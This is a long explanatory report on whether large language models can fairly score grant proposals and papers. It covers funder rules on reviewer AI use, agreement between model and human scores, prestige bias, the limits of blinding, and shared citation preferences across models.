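The European Research Council (ERC), which funds research across the European Union, forbids its reviewers to use AI to judge proposals. The ERC's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) bases the ban on two principles. Reviewers must keep proposals confidential, so they may not upload them to an online tool such as ChatGPT. They also may not delegate the evaluation, even to a model that runs privately on their own computer. They may not ask AI to summarise a proposal in place of reading it, assess the methods or novelty,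 draft a review, or check whether their review has missed something important. They may use AI to look up a topic or polish their language.

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) is more permissive. Its *AI guidelines for reviewers* let reviewers use AI to support their evaluation, as long as it doesn't replace their own judgement and the proposal stays confidential.

These rules are hard to enforce. Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, cite evidence that reviewers of papers often use LLMs even when they are told not to. Some scientific conferences manage LLM use instead of banning it. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine learning conference, offers reviewers AI suggestions after they draft a review. Of those who accepted the offer, 27 per cent then changed their drafts.

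### How closely do AI scores match human ones?

The best evidence on recent grant proposals comes from *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, from the three universities in the UKRI project, had access to 2,267 applications from 2023, roughly half in the social sciences and half in engineering and the physical sciences. UKRI required them to work in a secure environment without internet access, so they could use only models small enough to run there. They gave six such models the official assessment criteria, had each score every proposal several times, and averaged the scores.

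The models' scores themselves were not much use, because they were higher than the human reviewers' scores and closer together. In one funding call, the human scores had a standard deviation of 0.82 on a six-point scale, compared with 0.29 for the best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B. Thelwall and colleagues therefore compared the order in which people and models placed the proposals, using rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores give the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

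The table gives the results for Gemma. The last column converts each correlation into the chance that two sets of scores agree on which of two proposals is better, assuming the underlying scores follow a joint normal distribution. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Comparison | Rank correlation | Agreement on a pair of proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Model and average reviewer score | 0.26 | 59% |
| Model and a single reviewer | 0.19 | 56% |
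| Two reviewers | 0.24 | 58% |
| Model and average panel score | 0.17 | 56% |
| Model and a single panellist | 0.14 | 55% |
| Two panellists | 0.38 | 63% |

The model does slightly worse than a human reviewer on the fair comparison, which is between 0.19 and 0.24. Comparing the first and third rows makes the model look better than a reviewer, but an average of several reviewers' scores contains less random error than one reviewer's score, so anything that tracks their opinions will correlate better with the average.

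The low agreement between reviewers also limits how well any scorer can predict a single reviewer's score. Suppose each reviewer's score is the sum of a verdict that all reviewers share and an independent error. The correlation between two reviewers is 0.242, so a single reviewer correlates with the shared verdict at the square root of 0.242, or 0.492. The model correlates with a single reviewer at 0.186, so it correlates with the shared verdict at 0.186/0.492, or about 0.38. That is about three quarters of a single reviewer's correlation with the shared verdict, which is better than the model's raw correlation of 0.186 suggests.

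The gap is wider for panellists, the people who meet to rank the shortlisted proposals. Part of it may be an artefact, because panellists see the same reviewers' scores and comments before they give their own first score, which tends to make them agree with each other. The model saw no reviews and only two sections of each application, on the vision and the approach, although the criteria also covered the team, ethics and costs. Thelwall and colleagues therefore think their figures probably understate what the models can do.

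Whether this accuracy is good enough depends on how many proposals a funder wants to remove. If the model's scores and the average reviewer scores follow a joint normal distribution with the correlation in the first row, removing the model's lowest-ranked tenth of proposals would lose 3 to 4 per cent of those that reviewers would put in their top tenth. Removing the lower half, as CRANE did, would lose about 31 per cent of them. CRANE's tool may have been more or less accurate than Gemma, but it would need to be far more accurate than Gemma for a cut of that size to be safe.

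Removing the weakest proposals also doesn't settle the hardest decisions. The consultancy Technopolis Group points out that the decisive choices in a competitive call are often in the middle of the ranking. It also cites an Indian national programme in which automated screening risked excluding promising proposals before any expert saw them.

Older Swedish data show similar results. Sandström and Thelwall tested six models on 142 applications for medical fellowships from 1994, which are public under Swedish law. The models' correlations with the expert scores averaged 0.22. The highest was 0.33, from Gemma, which had seen only the titles and summaries. When two expert panels scored the same application, their scores correlated at 0.62, but this happened only 26 times, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.81.

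Giving the models the full proposals did not clearly help, and Gemma's correlation fell to 0.24. Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the models were guessing from patterns and not meaningfully evaluating the proposals. The models may have learned which topics and methods experts tend to like. Their scores also agreed with one another (0.34) more than with the experts' scores, which suggests that the models share tendencies that the experts do not.

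All these models are small by current standards, but the one test of leading models gives little reason to expect much better results from them, although it covers a different kind of proposal. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to compare proposals for research on AI safety. The researchers discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the test keeps only the judgements in which they were strongly confident. For the remaining 92 pairs of proposals, Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the chosen answer 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time. Someone who guessed on all 92 pairs would do at least that well about 4 per cent of the time.

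### Agreement with past decisions

All of these studies treat human judgement as the right answer. So does *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether LLMs can recognise sound research ideas. Ho and colleagues reconstructed 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR and labelled them with the soundness scores that the conference's reviewers gave. Baig and colleagues say explicitly that their test measures which proposals experienced researchers *prefer*. If human judges are biased, a model that shares their bias will score higher on such tests.

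A simple example shows how much copying reviewers' bias can raise a scorer's correlation with their scores. Suppose the average reviewer score is the sum of a proposal's quality and a bonus for the applicant's reputation. The bonus is uncorrelated with quality and has a quarter of its variance. A scorer that measures quality perfectly and ignores reputation would correlate with the reviewers' scores at 1/√1.25, or 0.89. A scorer that copies the reviewers' scores, including the bonus, would correlate with them at 1.

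Suppose B makes enough random errors to lower its correlation with the reviewers to 0.89, the same as A's. B's correlation with true quality is then only 0.8, while A's is still 1. A funder that compared the two with its past decisions would rate them as equally accurate, and would choose B if it made slightly fewer errors.

The Swedish expert scores that Sandström and Thelwall used to test the models are the ones in which Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold found bias against women in 1997. Female applicants had to be substantially more productive than male ones to get comparable scores. A model that matched those scores perfectly would have reproduced that bias. The low correlations may therefore be partly a good sign, but the data don't show whether the models' scores differed from the experts' because of how women were rated or for some other reason.

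Leaving out names may not solve this, because a text's topic, style or the equipment it mentions can still hint at the author's status. (The experiments described next test for status bias directly by changing only the name or institution.) Bias can also favor some topics over others. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, imagine two proposals to study news systems that use AI. One is about a language with few speakers and no dataset yet. The other is about English, and its applicant already has data and preliminary results. A panel could reasonably call the second more feasible. But if panels always choose this way, the lack of past research on the smaller language will keep it poorly studied. A model trained on such decisions would learn to prefer topics that already have data, and would be rated as accurate for doing so if it were tested against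 past decisions.

Funders could instead compare a scorer's ratings with the projects' outcomes, but outcomes are imperfect measures of a proposal's quality. Thelwall and colleagues note that a good idea can fail for reasons nobody could control, such as a vaccine having unexpected side effects. Citations may reflect the authors' fame. Later grants are an even worse measure. Applicants who narrowly won a Dutch Veni grant went on to win far more funding than those who narrowly missed out, although they didn't publish more and weren't cited more. A scorer that predicted later grants well might therefore be predicting who would benefit from the Matthew effect.

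The standard for judging a scorer's accuracy can also get worse once the scorer is in use. The la Caixa developers retrain their models every year, and they plan to count proposals that the screen removed in earlier rounds as examples of the bottom class, even though no expert scored them. The models will then learn what a bad proposal looks like partly from their own past choices, which two people approved after a quick read. If reviewers elsewhere use LLMs without saying so, human scores will also partly reflect how the models score, and agreement between human and model scores will rise without either becoming more accurate.

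UKRI's retrospective trial will have the same problem. It can show how many decisions AI would have changed, and UKRI can check how the funded projects that AI would have rejected turned out. But the proposals that AI would have funded and the panels rejected were usually never carried out, so the trial cannot show whether AI would have found good work that the panels missed.

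## Do AI scorers favour famous names and institutions?

Most AI scorers that researchers have tested give slightly higher marks to the same work when it carries a famous name, a prestigious university or an impressive record. The effects of names and universities are usually much smaller than in experiments on human reviewers, and some tests found none. Newer models have replaced nearly all the ones tested, but funders that need a model small enough to run on their own computers may still use some of the older ones.

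These tests for status bias adapt a method from hiring research, in which economists send employers similar CVs under different names and count the replies. An employer would notice the same CV arriving fifty times, but a model has no memory of earlier, separate requests, so researchers can submit one paper thousands of times. Repetition makes the average score for each version very precise, but it doesn't make a handful of papers more representative of other papers.

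### Prestigious universities

The largest of these audits, *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026), collected 402,500 responses about just ten papers, all recently published in *PNAS*, a leading general science journal. The responses came from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers combined 40 made-up authors with four real universities. These were Harvard and Stanford, plus Bridgewater State and California State Stanislaus, which are in the same states but have little standing in research. For each combination, the model acted 50 times as the journal's editor and 50 times as a reviewer.

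| | Harvard or Stanford | Bridgewater State or Stanislaus | No name or university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor's score out of 100 | 82.5 | 81.7 | 81.4 |
| Editor rejects without review | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Reviewer's score out of 100 | 72.4 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| Reviewer recommends rejection | 6.4% | 6.9% | 8.2% |

These differences are smaller than the title *Prestige over merit* suggests. Scores for the two kinds of university differ by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The reviewer's rejection rates differ by half a percentage point, and that difference comes entirely from the three biology papers, since the university made no difference to rejections in the physical or social sciences. Howell and colleagues call most of the effects on rejection fragile. Their most robust result on prestige is that the editor gave lower scores to authors from the less prestigious universities.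 Relative to men, women also fared worse with the reviewer at those universities than at Harvard or Stanford.

Their main result is that showing an author's identity cut the reviewer's rejections by 1.7 percentage points, or about a quarter of the average rate. But only 500 of the 80,500 recommendations were for anonymous papers, and the raw difference between the two average rates (8.2 and 6.7 per cent) could easily be chance (*p* = 0.22).

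The audit also couldn't test whether prestige outweighs merit, because all ten papers had passed review at the same journal. Where the model distinguished between papers, the text seems to have mattered far more than the author. The editor's rejection rate was 10.0 per cent whatever the author's university, gender or race, which suggests it rejected the same paper almost every time and the other nine almost never.

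Small differences in scores can still matter when few applicants win. Suppose a funder supports the top 5 per cent of proposals, scores follow a normal distribution, and applicants from prestigious universities score 0.08 standard deviations higher than equally good applicants from other universities, the same gap as in the editor's scores. If half the applicants come from each group, about 5.4 per cent of those from prestigious universities would win, compared with 4.6 per cent of the others. Applicants from prestigious universities would get nearly a fifth more grants for work of the same quality. Howell and colleagues expect the bias to be larger for unpublished work, since more of it is close to the line between acceptance and rejection.

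Models other than GPT-4o-mini also favour prestigious universities. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 252 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. They gave each paper an author from one of eight highly ranked universities or eight lower-ranked ones and compared the ratings. All nine models favoured the highly ranked universities, but most comparisons were ties. For accepted papers, GPT-4o-mini gave the author from the higher-ranked university a better rating in 15 per cent of comparisons and a worse one in 6 per cent. The gap was largest for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, where the figures were 25 and 7 per cent.

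Macharla Vasu and colleagues argue that the ties hide a stronger bias, but for one small model, Ministral 8B, finer ratings broke the ties without showing a stronger preference. A model normally gives the whole-number rating it calculates to be most probable. The researchers also averaged all the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. With these finer ratings, where even a difference of 0.01 points counted as a win, the higher-ranked university won 69 per cent of comparisons instead of 4 per cent, and the lower-ranked university won 27 per cent instead of 1.5. Leaving out ties, the higher-ranked university won 74 per cent of comparisons with whole-number ratings and 72 per cent with the finer ones.

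In their simulated acceptance decisions, 17 per cent of the papers that Gemini would otherwise have rejected rose above the acceptance line when a highly ranked university was added, compared with 10 per cent when a lower-ranked one was added. Of the papers it would otherwise have accepted, 10 per cent fell below the line with a highly ranked university and 17 per cent with a lower-ranked one. Adding any university therefore changed many decisions in both directions, and prestige accounts for a difference of about seven percentage points.

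Two studies from 2026 found no significant effect. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* (2026) tested whether five open models could guess which quarter of the journal rankings each of 200 papers came from. They judged each paper three times, with no affiliation, with the US National Institutes of Health, and with the Walter Reed Army Institute. The affiliation made no significant difference for any model, although two results came close to significance (*p* = 0.054 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.08 for Gemma 2). This is weak evidence that the models are fair. Walter Reed is also well known, and a choice between four broad categories can hide small shifts. The statistical test also treated the three versions of each paper as unrelated papers, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

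The other null result is more convincing because it is based on finer scores. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL gave average scores of 7.44 to papers with high-prestige authors, 7.38 to those with low-prestige authors and 7.43 to anonymous ones. Pixtral-Large's scores were just as close together. Prestige also made no significant difference to how often the models found errors in flawed papers.

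The wording of the cue may explain some of the disagreement. *When AI reviews science* (2026) told the model an institution's status outright, so the model did not have to infer it from a university's name. Saying that a paper came from a "lesser-known institution" lowered its score by 0.72 points on average, more than four times the gain from saying it came from a "world-leading lab".

### Famous names and long records

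In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes (2025) put famous names on economics papers. They took 27 papers from high-, middle- and low-ranked journals, added three written by AI, and combined each paper with 30 names and ten affiliations, one of them blank. GPT-4o-mini evaluated each of the 9,030 versions three times, for a total of 27,090 evaluations.

The model rated how likely each paper was to be accepted by one of the five leading economics journals, on a scale from 0 to 10. Changing the author from a lower-ranked economist to one of the most prominent raised the rating by 0.30 points. Adding a Harvard affiliation raised it by 0.19 points and MIT by 0.24, compared with no affiliation. These effects were small next to the 3.26-point gap between papers from middle-ranking and low-ranked journals. But papers from the leading journals scored only 0.21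 points more than those from the middle group, less than the increase from a famous name.

The same pattern appeared when the model rated how competitive each paper would be for a major research grant. Papers from middle-ranking and leading journals scored almost the same, 1.98 and 1.99 points above those from low-ranked journals. A Harvard affiliation added 0.25 points and a famous author's name added 0.17. The model could identify weak papers, but among the rest, the author's name or institution affected the rating more than the journal's rank did.

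In a later version of the paper, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) compared four models. GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B favoured well-known authors, but Claude 3.5 Haiku did not. All four favoured MIT. The result for Gemma is especially relevant to funding because the same model's scores came closest to those of British reviewers in the UKRI project.

An author's record seems to have a larger effect than their university. Macharla Vasu and colleagues told their models that an author had either 100 publications at top venues or none. GPT-4o-mini and two other models rated the author with 100 publications higher in more than 40 per cent of comparisons, and the opposite result was rare for every model. Senior researchers also got higher ratings than undergraduates. These contrasts are extreme, and few competitions include both someone with 100 major publications and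 someone with none. Even so, the result is a reason for caution in grant review, where the model may receive a full CV.

Sajeva and Merialdo (2026), in *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, tested how fuller information about authors affected the scores given by four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3. They added a fake CV, either strong or weak, to 500 abstracts and famous researchers' names to another 1,000. Weak CVs lowered scores more consistently than strong CVs or famous names raised them. The smallest model was generally the least affected, perhaps because it had learned less about real scientists and institutions, although the researchers say the cause is unclear.

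The way the researchers selected abstracts probably exaggerates these effects. They looked for gains only among the lowest-scoring tenth and for losses only among the highest-scoring tenth, because many abstracts already had the highest possible marks. When a prompt changes slightly, unusually low scores tend to rise and unusually high scores tend to fall, whatever the added text contains. The researchers could have separated this drift from bias by also testing neutral CVs, but they did not.

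Howell and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out why a university's name might affect a score. They asked another small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, to invent 8,000 academic CVs for the same names and universities. The invented academics at the less prestigious universities had 37 per cent as many publications and 26 per cent as many citations as those at Harvard or Stanford, after adjusting for field, gender and race. They were also much less likely to have tenure, although in national data academics at less prestigious universities are more likely to have it. The model gave nearly everyone, including the staff of Bridgewater State, a doctorate from a prestigious university.

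A model with these associations could treat a university's name as if it were a whole CV. But the experiment doesn't show that this happened in the audit, since a different model wrote the CVs. The prompts also stated each person's gender and race and whether their university was prestigious, which may have led the model to exaggerate the differences.

### Having any name at all

GPT-4o-mini also gave lower scores to papers without an author's name. In the study by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, papers with randomly generated names scored about as well as those with the names of lower-ranked economists. Removing the name lowered a paper's score by about half a point on the acceptance scale and 1.2 points on the funding scale. The drop in the funding score is seven times the bonus for a famous name, but its exact size is uncertain because it is based on only 30 anonymous submissions.

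Human reviewers in the Nobel laureate experiment, by contrast, were harsher on a paper with an unknown author's name than on one with no name. For these models, a missing name may be unusual enough to count against a paper. Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large were exceptions, scoring anonymous papers about the same as named ones. Still, because of this effect, a funder shouldn't compare a blinded proposal's score with an unblinded one's.

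### Do the newest models do it too?

Few tests cover models from late 2026. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The test used four unpublished documents by Popov, including an exam answer and part of a popular book. Popov changed only the filename, for example from "Document" to "Document from Sergey" or "Document from Chen", and asked each model to score the writing from 0 to 10. Each model scored every version 152 times.

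A human name raised the average score by between 0.03 and 0.25 points, depending on the name and the model. The choice of name made little difference on average, but it could make a large difference for a particular document. Gemini's scores for "Chen" averaged only 0.05 points below those for "Sergey", but they were 0.24 points higher on the exam answer and 0.35 points lower on the book extract. The largest difference between any two filenames for a single document was 0.85 points, in Claude's scores, compared with a gap of only 1.9 points between Claude's average scores for the best and worst documents.

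A funder could therefore find no bias on average while a name still helped some applicants and hurt others. Popov's experiment doesn't show whether current models favour prestige, because neither name was famous and the task was to judge writing. The results also depended on how the file was supplied. When Popov repeated one test but uploaded the file instead of putting its name and text into the prompt, a label that had raised Claude's score lowered it slightly.

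### Are the models less biased than people?

The measured effects are smaller in models than in human reviewers. In the experiment by Tomkins and colleagues, seeing a top university multiplied human reviewers' odds of a positive recommendation by 1.58. In the audit by Howell and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's odds of not recommending rejection were 1.08 times as high for Harvard or Stanford as for the two less prestigious universities. The ratio is about 1.3 when the comparison is with anonymous papers, which is closer to what Tomkins and colleagues measured. But part of that is the bonus for having any name, and the estimate is uncertain because there were few responses for anonymous papers.

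An earlier study, *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research*, had a similar result. GPT-3.5 judged 30 abstracts with 30 different affiliations, and its acceptance rate differed by only 1.7 per cent between higher- and lower-ranked institutions. The paper compares this with a 12.5 per cent difference reported for human reviewers.

None of these comparisons gave people and models the same papers and names. In the Nobel laureate experiment, about half of the human reviewers who saw no name wanted to reject the unpublished paper, so a small change in opinion could change many recommendations. The *PNAS* papers were far from rejection, which left less room for a name to affect the decision. Pataranutaporn and colleagues warn against comparing their results directly with the Nobel experiment for a similar reason. The contrast in fame also differed, since few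 names impress an economist as much as a Nobel laureate's.

Current evidence supports the fairly narrow claim that the older models usually changed their scores less than human reviewers did when only the university on a paper changed. It is less clear that they would do so for a grant application with a long CV attached, and no experiment has compared the two directly.

### Does hiding the name work?

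Asking a model to be fair may not be enough, but the evidence is weak. Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini stricter criteria and added a sentence about papers by famous authors or from prestigious institutions. The model recommended fewer papers for acceptance, but authors from Harvard and MIT kept an advantage of about two percentage points. However, the researchers only described such papers as "more likely to receive attention and scrutiny" and did not tell the model to ignore who wrote them, so this was a poor test of a fairness instruction.

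Removing names and universities before the model sees the text is more reliable, but it can fail too. When Howell and colleagues removed the authors' names from their ten papers, GPT-4o-mini still correctly identified who wrote six of them. The model's training data included earlier versions or news coverage of those six, so it could connect the text with its authors, even though it had no internet access and the journal published the papers after the training data ended.

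Ten papers are too few to give a precise rate. If they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent. It also isn't known whether recognising an author changes a score as much as seeing the name does. If it does, removing the names from these ten papers would have eliminated only about 40 per cent of the effect.

This also casts some doubt on the other audits. Pataranutaporn and colleagues chose recent papers so that the model could not link them to their authors, but economists often circulate papers for years before a journal publishes them. If GPT-4o-mini associated some of the texts with their real authors, the anonymous papers weren't anonymous, and the false names may have had less effect than they would on unfamiliar work.

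A model may be able to infer who wrote a paper without having seen it before. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave models only the titles and abstracts of papers published after their training. The models narrowed the likely authors to a small group more efficiently than people did. Grant proposals are usually confidential, so a model is unlikely to have seen the text, but most proposals build on the applicant's published work. Blinding may also protect unknown applicants less than it seems to, because if a model can identify famous applicants from their topics and methods, they keep their advantage while everyone else is anonymous.

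Howell and colleagues dealt with the problem by altering the titles and abstracts until GPT-4o-mini could no longer name the authors. This worked for an experiment, but a funder would have to check that the changes didn't alter the proposal's meaning or quality. Even when the model can't name an author, the text may still contain clues to the person's status.

Before relying on a blinded score, a funder could ask the model to guess who wrote a sample of blinded proposals and where they work, and check whether its guesses are better than chance. AlphaGalileo's *AI evaluates texts without bias—until source is revealed* recommends scoring the same text with and without its source and looking for a difference. Popov's results suggest comparing the scores of individual proposals as well as the averages. This comparison can miss bias if the model recognises the author in both versions, so it works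 best alongside the guessing test.

AI scores can still be useful when the author's name is hidden. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) reports that finance papers with a model score one standard deviation higher were 44 per cent more likely to appear in one of the field's three leading journals within two years, after adjusting for the authors' reputations. The researchers also concluded that the scores didn't simply reflect memorised information about where the papers had been published. The scores therefore partly reflected something in the text beyond the authors' fame, although human editors decide which papers are published.

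Complete blinding is harder for grants, because many funders want to know whether the applicant can carry out the work. The model could score only the project description, with names and self-references removed, while people assess the applicant's record separately. The funder would have to blind every proposal in the competition, or the model might mark down the anonymous ones.

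## Do models still favour the same papers when names are hidden?

Models still favoured the same papers in the one experiment that hid every visible sign of status. Eleven models from three companies chose which papers to cite based on their titles and abstracts, and their choices largely agreed. Experts who did part of the same task showed no such pattern. However, the models were choosing references rather than scoring proposals, and it isn't clear whether their choices reflected the papers' past fame, picked up in training, or a shared preference for certain kinds of abstract.

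### References from memory

Earlier studies asked models to suggest references without looking anything up. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (2025), Algaba, Holst and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of 10,000 papers and asked for as many references as each paper had. Only about 43 per cent of the roughly 275,000 suggestions matched a real publication. Of those that did, about 90 per cent were among the most-cited tenth of papers in their field and year. More than 60 per cent were in the top 1 per cent, over twice the share among the papers' own references. The same group had found a similar skew towards highly cited papers in a smaller study in 2024.

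The reason for this tilt is unclear. Part of it comes from the training text, which mentions famous papers more often and so makes a model more likely to reproduce their titles correctly. If the model gets an obscure paper's title wrong, the suggestion counts as invented and is excluded from the comparison. To check how much this mattered, Algaba and colleagues compared the suggestions that were real for each paper with an equal number of the most-cited references from its actual list. The suggestions still had more citations, so the exclusions don't explain the whole tilt. The model may also favour papers for their fame, or famous papers may simply be more relevant. The suggestions fitted the content of the papers about as well as the authors' own references did.

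Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed citing sentences from 1,746 papers on language technology and had six models write new ones. The papers came out after the models' training had ended, so the models could not have memorised the reference lists. The models still chose papers up to 4.5 times as highly cited as the ones people had chosen. The difference was largest where the new sentence endorsed the cited work and much smaller where it criticised the work. In the critical sentences, two models chose slightly less-cited papers than people did.

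The models showed less favouritism towards personal connections than people did. People cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7 to 10 per cent of the cases that Liu and colleagues could trace, compared with at most 1.6 per cent for any model. This might help an unknown scientist who lacks such connections, but only if the model has information about her work.

### Memory as a measure of impact

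Shen, Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *LLM-Metrics*, propose using this uneven memory to measure a paper's impact. They asked 17 models multiple-choice questions about the titles, authors, methods and venues of 549 computer science papers from 2023 and 2024. Papers the models remembered better tended to have more citations by May 2026, but the rank correlation was only 0.15. They report that a model built to predict citations reached 0.83 on biomedical papers.

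Shen and colleagues argue that the models were not just relying on memorised citation counts. The correlation was higher for papers from 2024 (0.19), which had hardly any citations when training ended, than for those from 2023 (0.06). But there were only 134 papers from 2024, and a difference this large would arise by chance nearly one time in five. The overall correlation of 0.15 is also well above the weighted average for the two years, 0.09, probably because the older papers had more time to become well known and well cited.

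Questions about authors were the best at separating highly cited papers from the rest. This may reflect the authors' fame more than the papers themselves, because the wrong answers were the names of other prominent researchers. A model that always guessed a famous name would do better on famous authors' papers even if it remembered nothing about the papers. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may partly reflect an author's visibility. A funder that used this measure would bring back the influence of fame that blinding is supposed to remove.

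### Choosing from a fixed list

Alemohammad and colleagues gave models a list of papers to cite from, so the models didn't have to produce references from memory. They collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small AI model to imitate a larger one. Each paper had between 50 and 500 citations, which excluded both obscure papers and classics. They gave a model 30 of these papers at a time, drawn at random, and asked it to write a short review or position piece citing at most ten. They kept the real titles and abstracts, but used invented surnames and random years, and left out journals and citation counts.

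Each model did this 120 times, so each paper appeared about 30 times. The limit of ten was essential because without it, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and their choices looked no different from random ones.

The researchers compared each model with a random selector that was given the same panels and cited the same number of papers. Even random selection gives some papers more citations than others, and the top tenth (12 papers) gets 15.6 per cent of the citations. For the models, the figure was between 23.3 and 30.2 per cent. The table shows six of the eleven models.

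| Selector | Citations going to the top 12 papers | Papers it never cited, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.2% | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.3% | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.1% | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 24.3% | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3% | 2 |
| Random selection | 15.6% | 0 |

A share of 30 per cent is close to the maximum this design allows. Gemini's top 12 papers averaged about 30 citations each, and an average paper appeared only about 30 times, so the model must have cited those papers most times they appeared. Because of this limit, these percentages can't be compared with the share of citations that elite scientists hold in the real literature, where one paper can receive thousands.

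Luck is even less likely to explain the neglected papers. If a model had a one-in-three chance of citing each paper whenever it appeared, a given paper would have about a 3 in 100,000 chance of never being cited. In 4,000 simulations, random selection never left out more than one paper, while the models left out between 2 and 20.

### One map for eleven models

Alemohammad and colleagues describe each model's preferences with a list of 120 numbers, one for each paper, which they call the model's map. Each number is the share of the paper's appearances in which the model cited it, minus the share expected from random selection. The average correlation between two models' maps was 0.65, or 0.71 after correcting for sampling noise. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more (0.77 to 0.83) than models from different companies (0.63 to 0.70).

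Different AI models share a stable ranking of the same papers, called the **shared preference map**. Scaled up or down for each model, this ranking accounts for 68 to 73 per cent of the variation across the eleven models' maps. It also shows in individual decisions. When all eleven models had seen a paper, none of them cited it in 19 per cent of cases. If each model had independently cited a third of the papers, this would have happened about 1 per cent of the time.

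Using several companies' models doesn't help much. Suppose that *L* models have equally strong preferences and that any two of their maps have a correlation of *c*. Dividing the work equally among them leaves a fraction *c* + (1 − *c*)/*L* of the excess concentration, because only their individual preferences average out. With eleven models and a correlation of 0.65 to 0.71, between 68 and 74 per cent would remain. Alemohammad and colleagues measured 72 per cent. Adding more models of the same kind could never bring the fraction below *c*.

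The best weighting they could find used only the three models with the weakest preferences, and it still left about 55 per cent of the excess. The best of those three left 60 per cent on its own, so most of the improvement came from dropping the models with stronger preferences, and little came from combining different models.

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that human biases are spread over many people with different expertise, while AI reviewers trained on similar data probably share theirs, so agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. This is a fair warning, but human reviewers can share biases too. As a group, they judged a paper much more favourably when it carried a Nobel laureate's name.

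### Would experts choose the same papers?

If some of the 120 papers are more worth citing, any competent reader should favour them. Alemohammad and colleagues tested this by giving the same panels, with the same limit of ten, to eight researchers who knew the field, and who completed 53 of the 120 prompts.

| On the same 53 prompts | Citations going to the top 12 papers | Papers never cited |
|---|---|---|
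| Eleven models | 24.5–31.9% | 8–26 |
| Experts, pooled | 18.9% | 2 |
| Random selection | 18.7% | 1.6 |

Even when the models only had to pick papers, as the experts did, they concentrated their choices far more than the experts, and some left out as many as 53 papers. So the models' additional task of writing about the papers doesn't explain the difference.

The comparison's weakness is that one expert completed 41 of the 53 prompts, so the result is largely about one reader. Pooling many readers can make opposite tastes cancel out, so a varied group might look random even if every member had strong preferences. That can't be the main explanation here, because this expert's choices looked random on their own.

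This reader also had no detectable favourites, which is strange. Someone with steady opinions about 120 papers should keep choosing the same ones, but this reader's preferences in one half of the prompts barely predicted those in the other half. They also agreed with the models' preferences no more often than chance. The papers may have been about equally worth citing, or the reader may have spread the citations around on purpose or grown careless after looking through 41 panels of 30 abstracts. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

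Alemohammad and colleagues estimate that any stable preference among the experts was at most 7.5 per cent as strong as the average model's, though they don't present this as a formal confidence limit. The models clearly had a preference that these experts lacked, but this doesn't show that the models chose badly, because choices that look random are a poor standard of good judgement.

### When model-written papers join the pool

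Alemohammad and colleagues then ran eleven more rounds with eight models from OpenAI and Google. The panels were still random, and after each round the 120 papers a model had just written joined its pool. By the last round, each pool held 1,440 papers, and an average panel contained only 2.4 of the real ones.

When a real paper appeared in a panel, the models cited it 33 per cent of the time at the start and 63 per cent by the end, while the rate under random selection stayed at about 32 per cent. The models' rate can rise even if their preference for real papers stays the same, because each model can cite only up to ten of the 30 papers in a panel. If all 30 are real, it has to leave out at least 20, however strongly it favours real papers, but if only two or three are real, it can cite them all.

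The researchers tested this explanation by comparing panels within the same round. All eight models cited a real paper less often when the panel contained more of the other real papers, although for two models the effect was small enough to be chance. Competition may not explain the whole rise, however. The models cited later generations of model-written papers less often than the first, so weaker model-written papers may also have contributed.

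Real papers' share of all citations fell from 100 to 16 per cent, because they made up only 8 per cent of the papers in the final panels. A real paper was therefore better off whenever it was shown to a model, but this happened so rarely that it received far fewer citations overall.

Being cited never made a paper more likely to appear again, so this is not the kind of feedback loop that Merton or Price described. Repetition did not strengthen the models' preferences either. By the last round, the top tenth of papers received 31 to 40 per cent of the citations, compared with the 29 per cent they would have received if papers had been selected at random from the larger pool. This excess was no bigger than at the start.

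### Absorbed fame or shared taste?

There are two plausible reasons why the models favour the same papers when names are hidden. They may have learned from their training data which papers scientists cite, in which case past fame still affects their choices. Or they may share an idea of how a good paper reads, in which case they would concentrate citations even if no author were famous.

The preferences come mainly from the text. When Alemohammad and colleagues swapped titles and abstracts between papers but left the invented surnames and years in place, GPT-5 mini's preferences followed the text almost completely. Text accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in its map. The invented surnames and years accounted for about 5 per cent, although they carried no information. Meaningless filenames also changed the scores in Popov's test.

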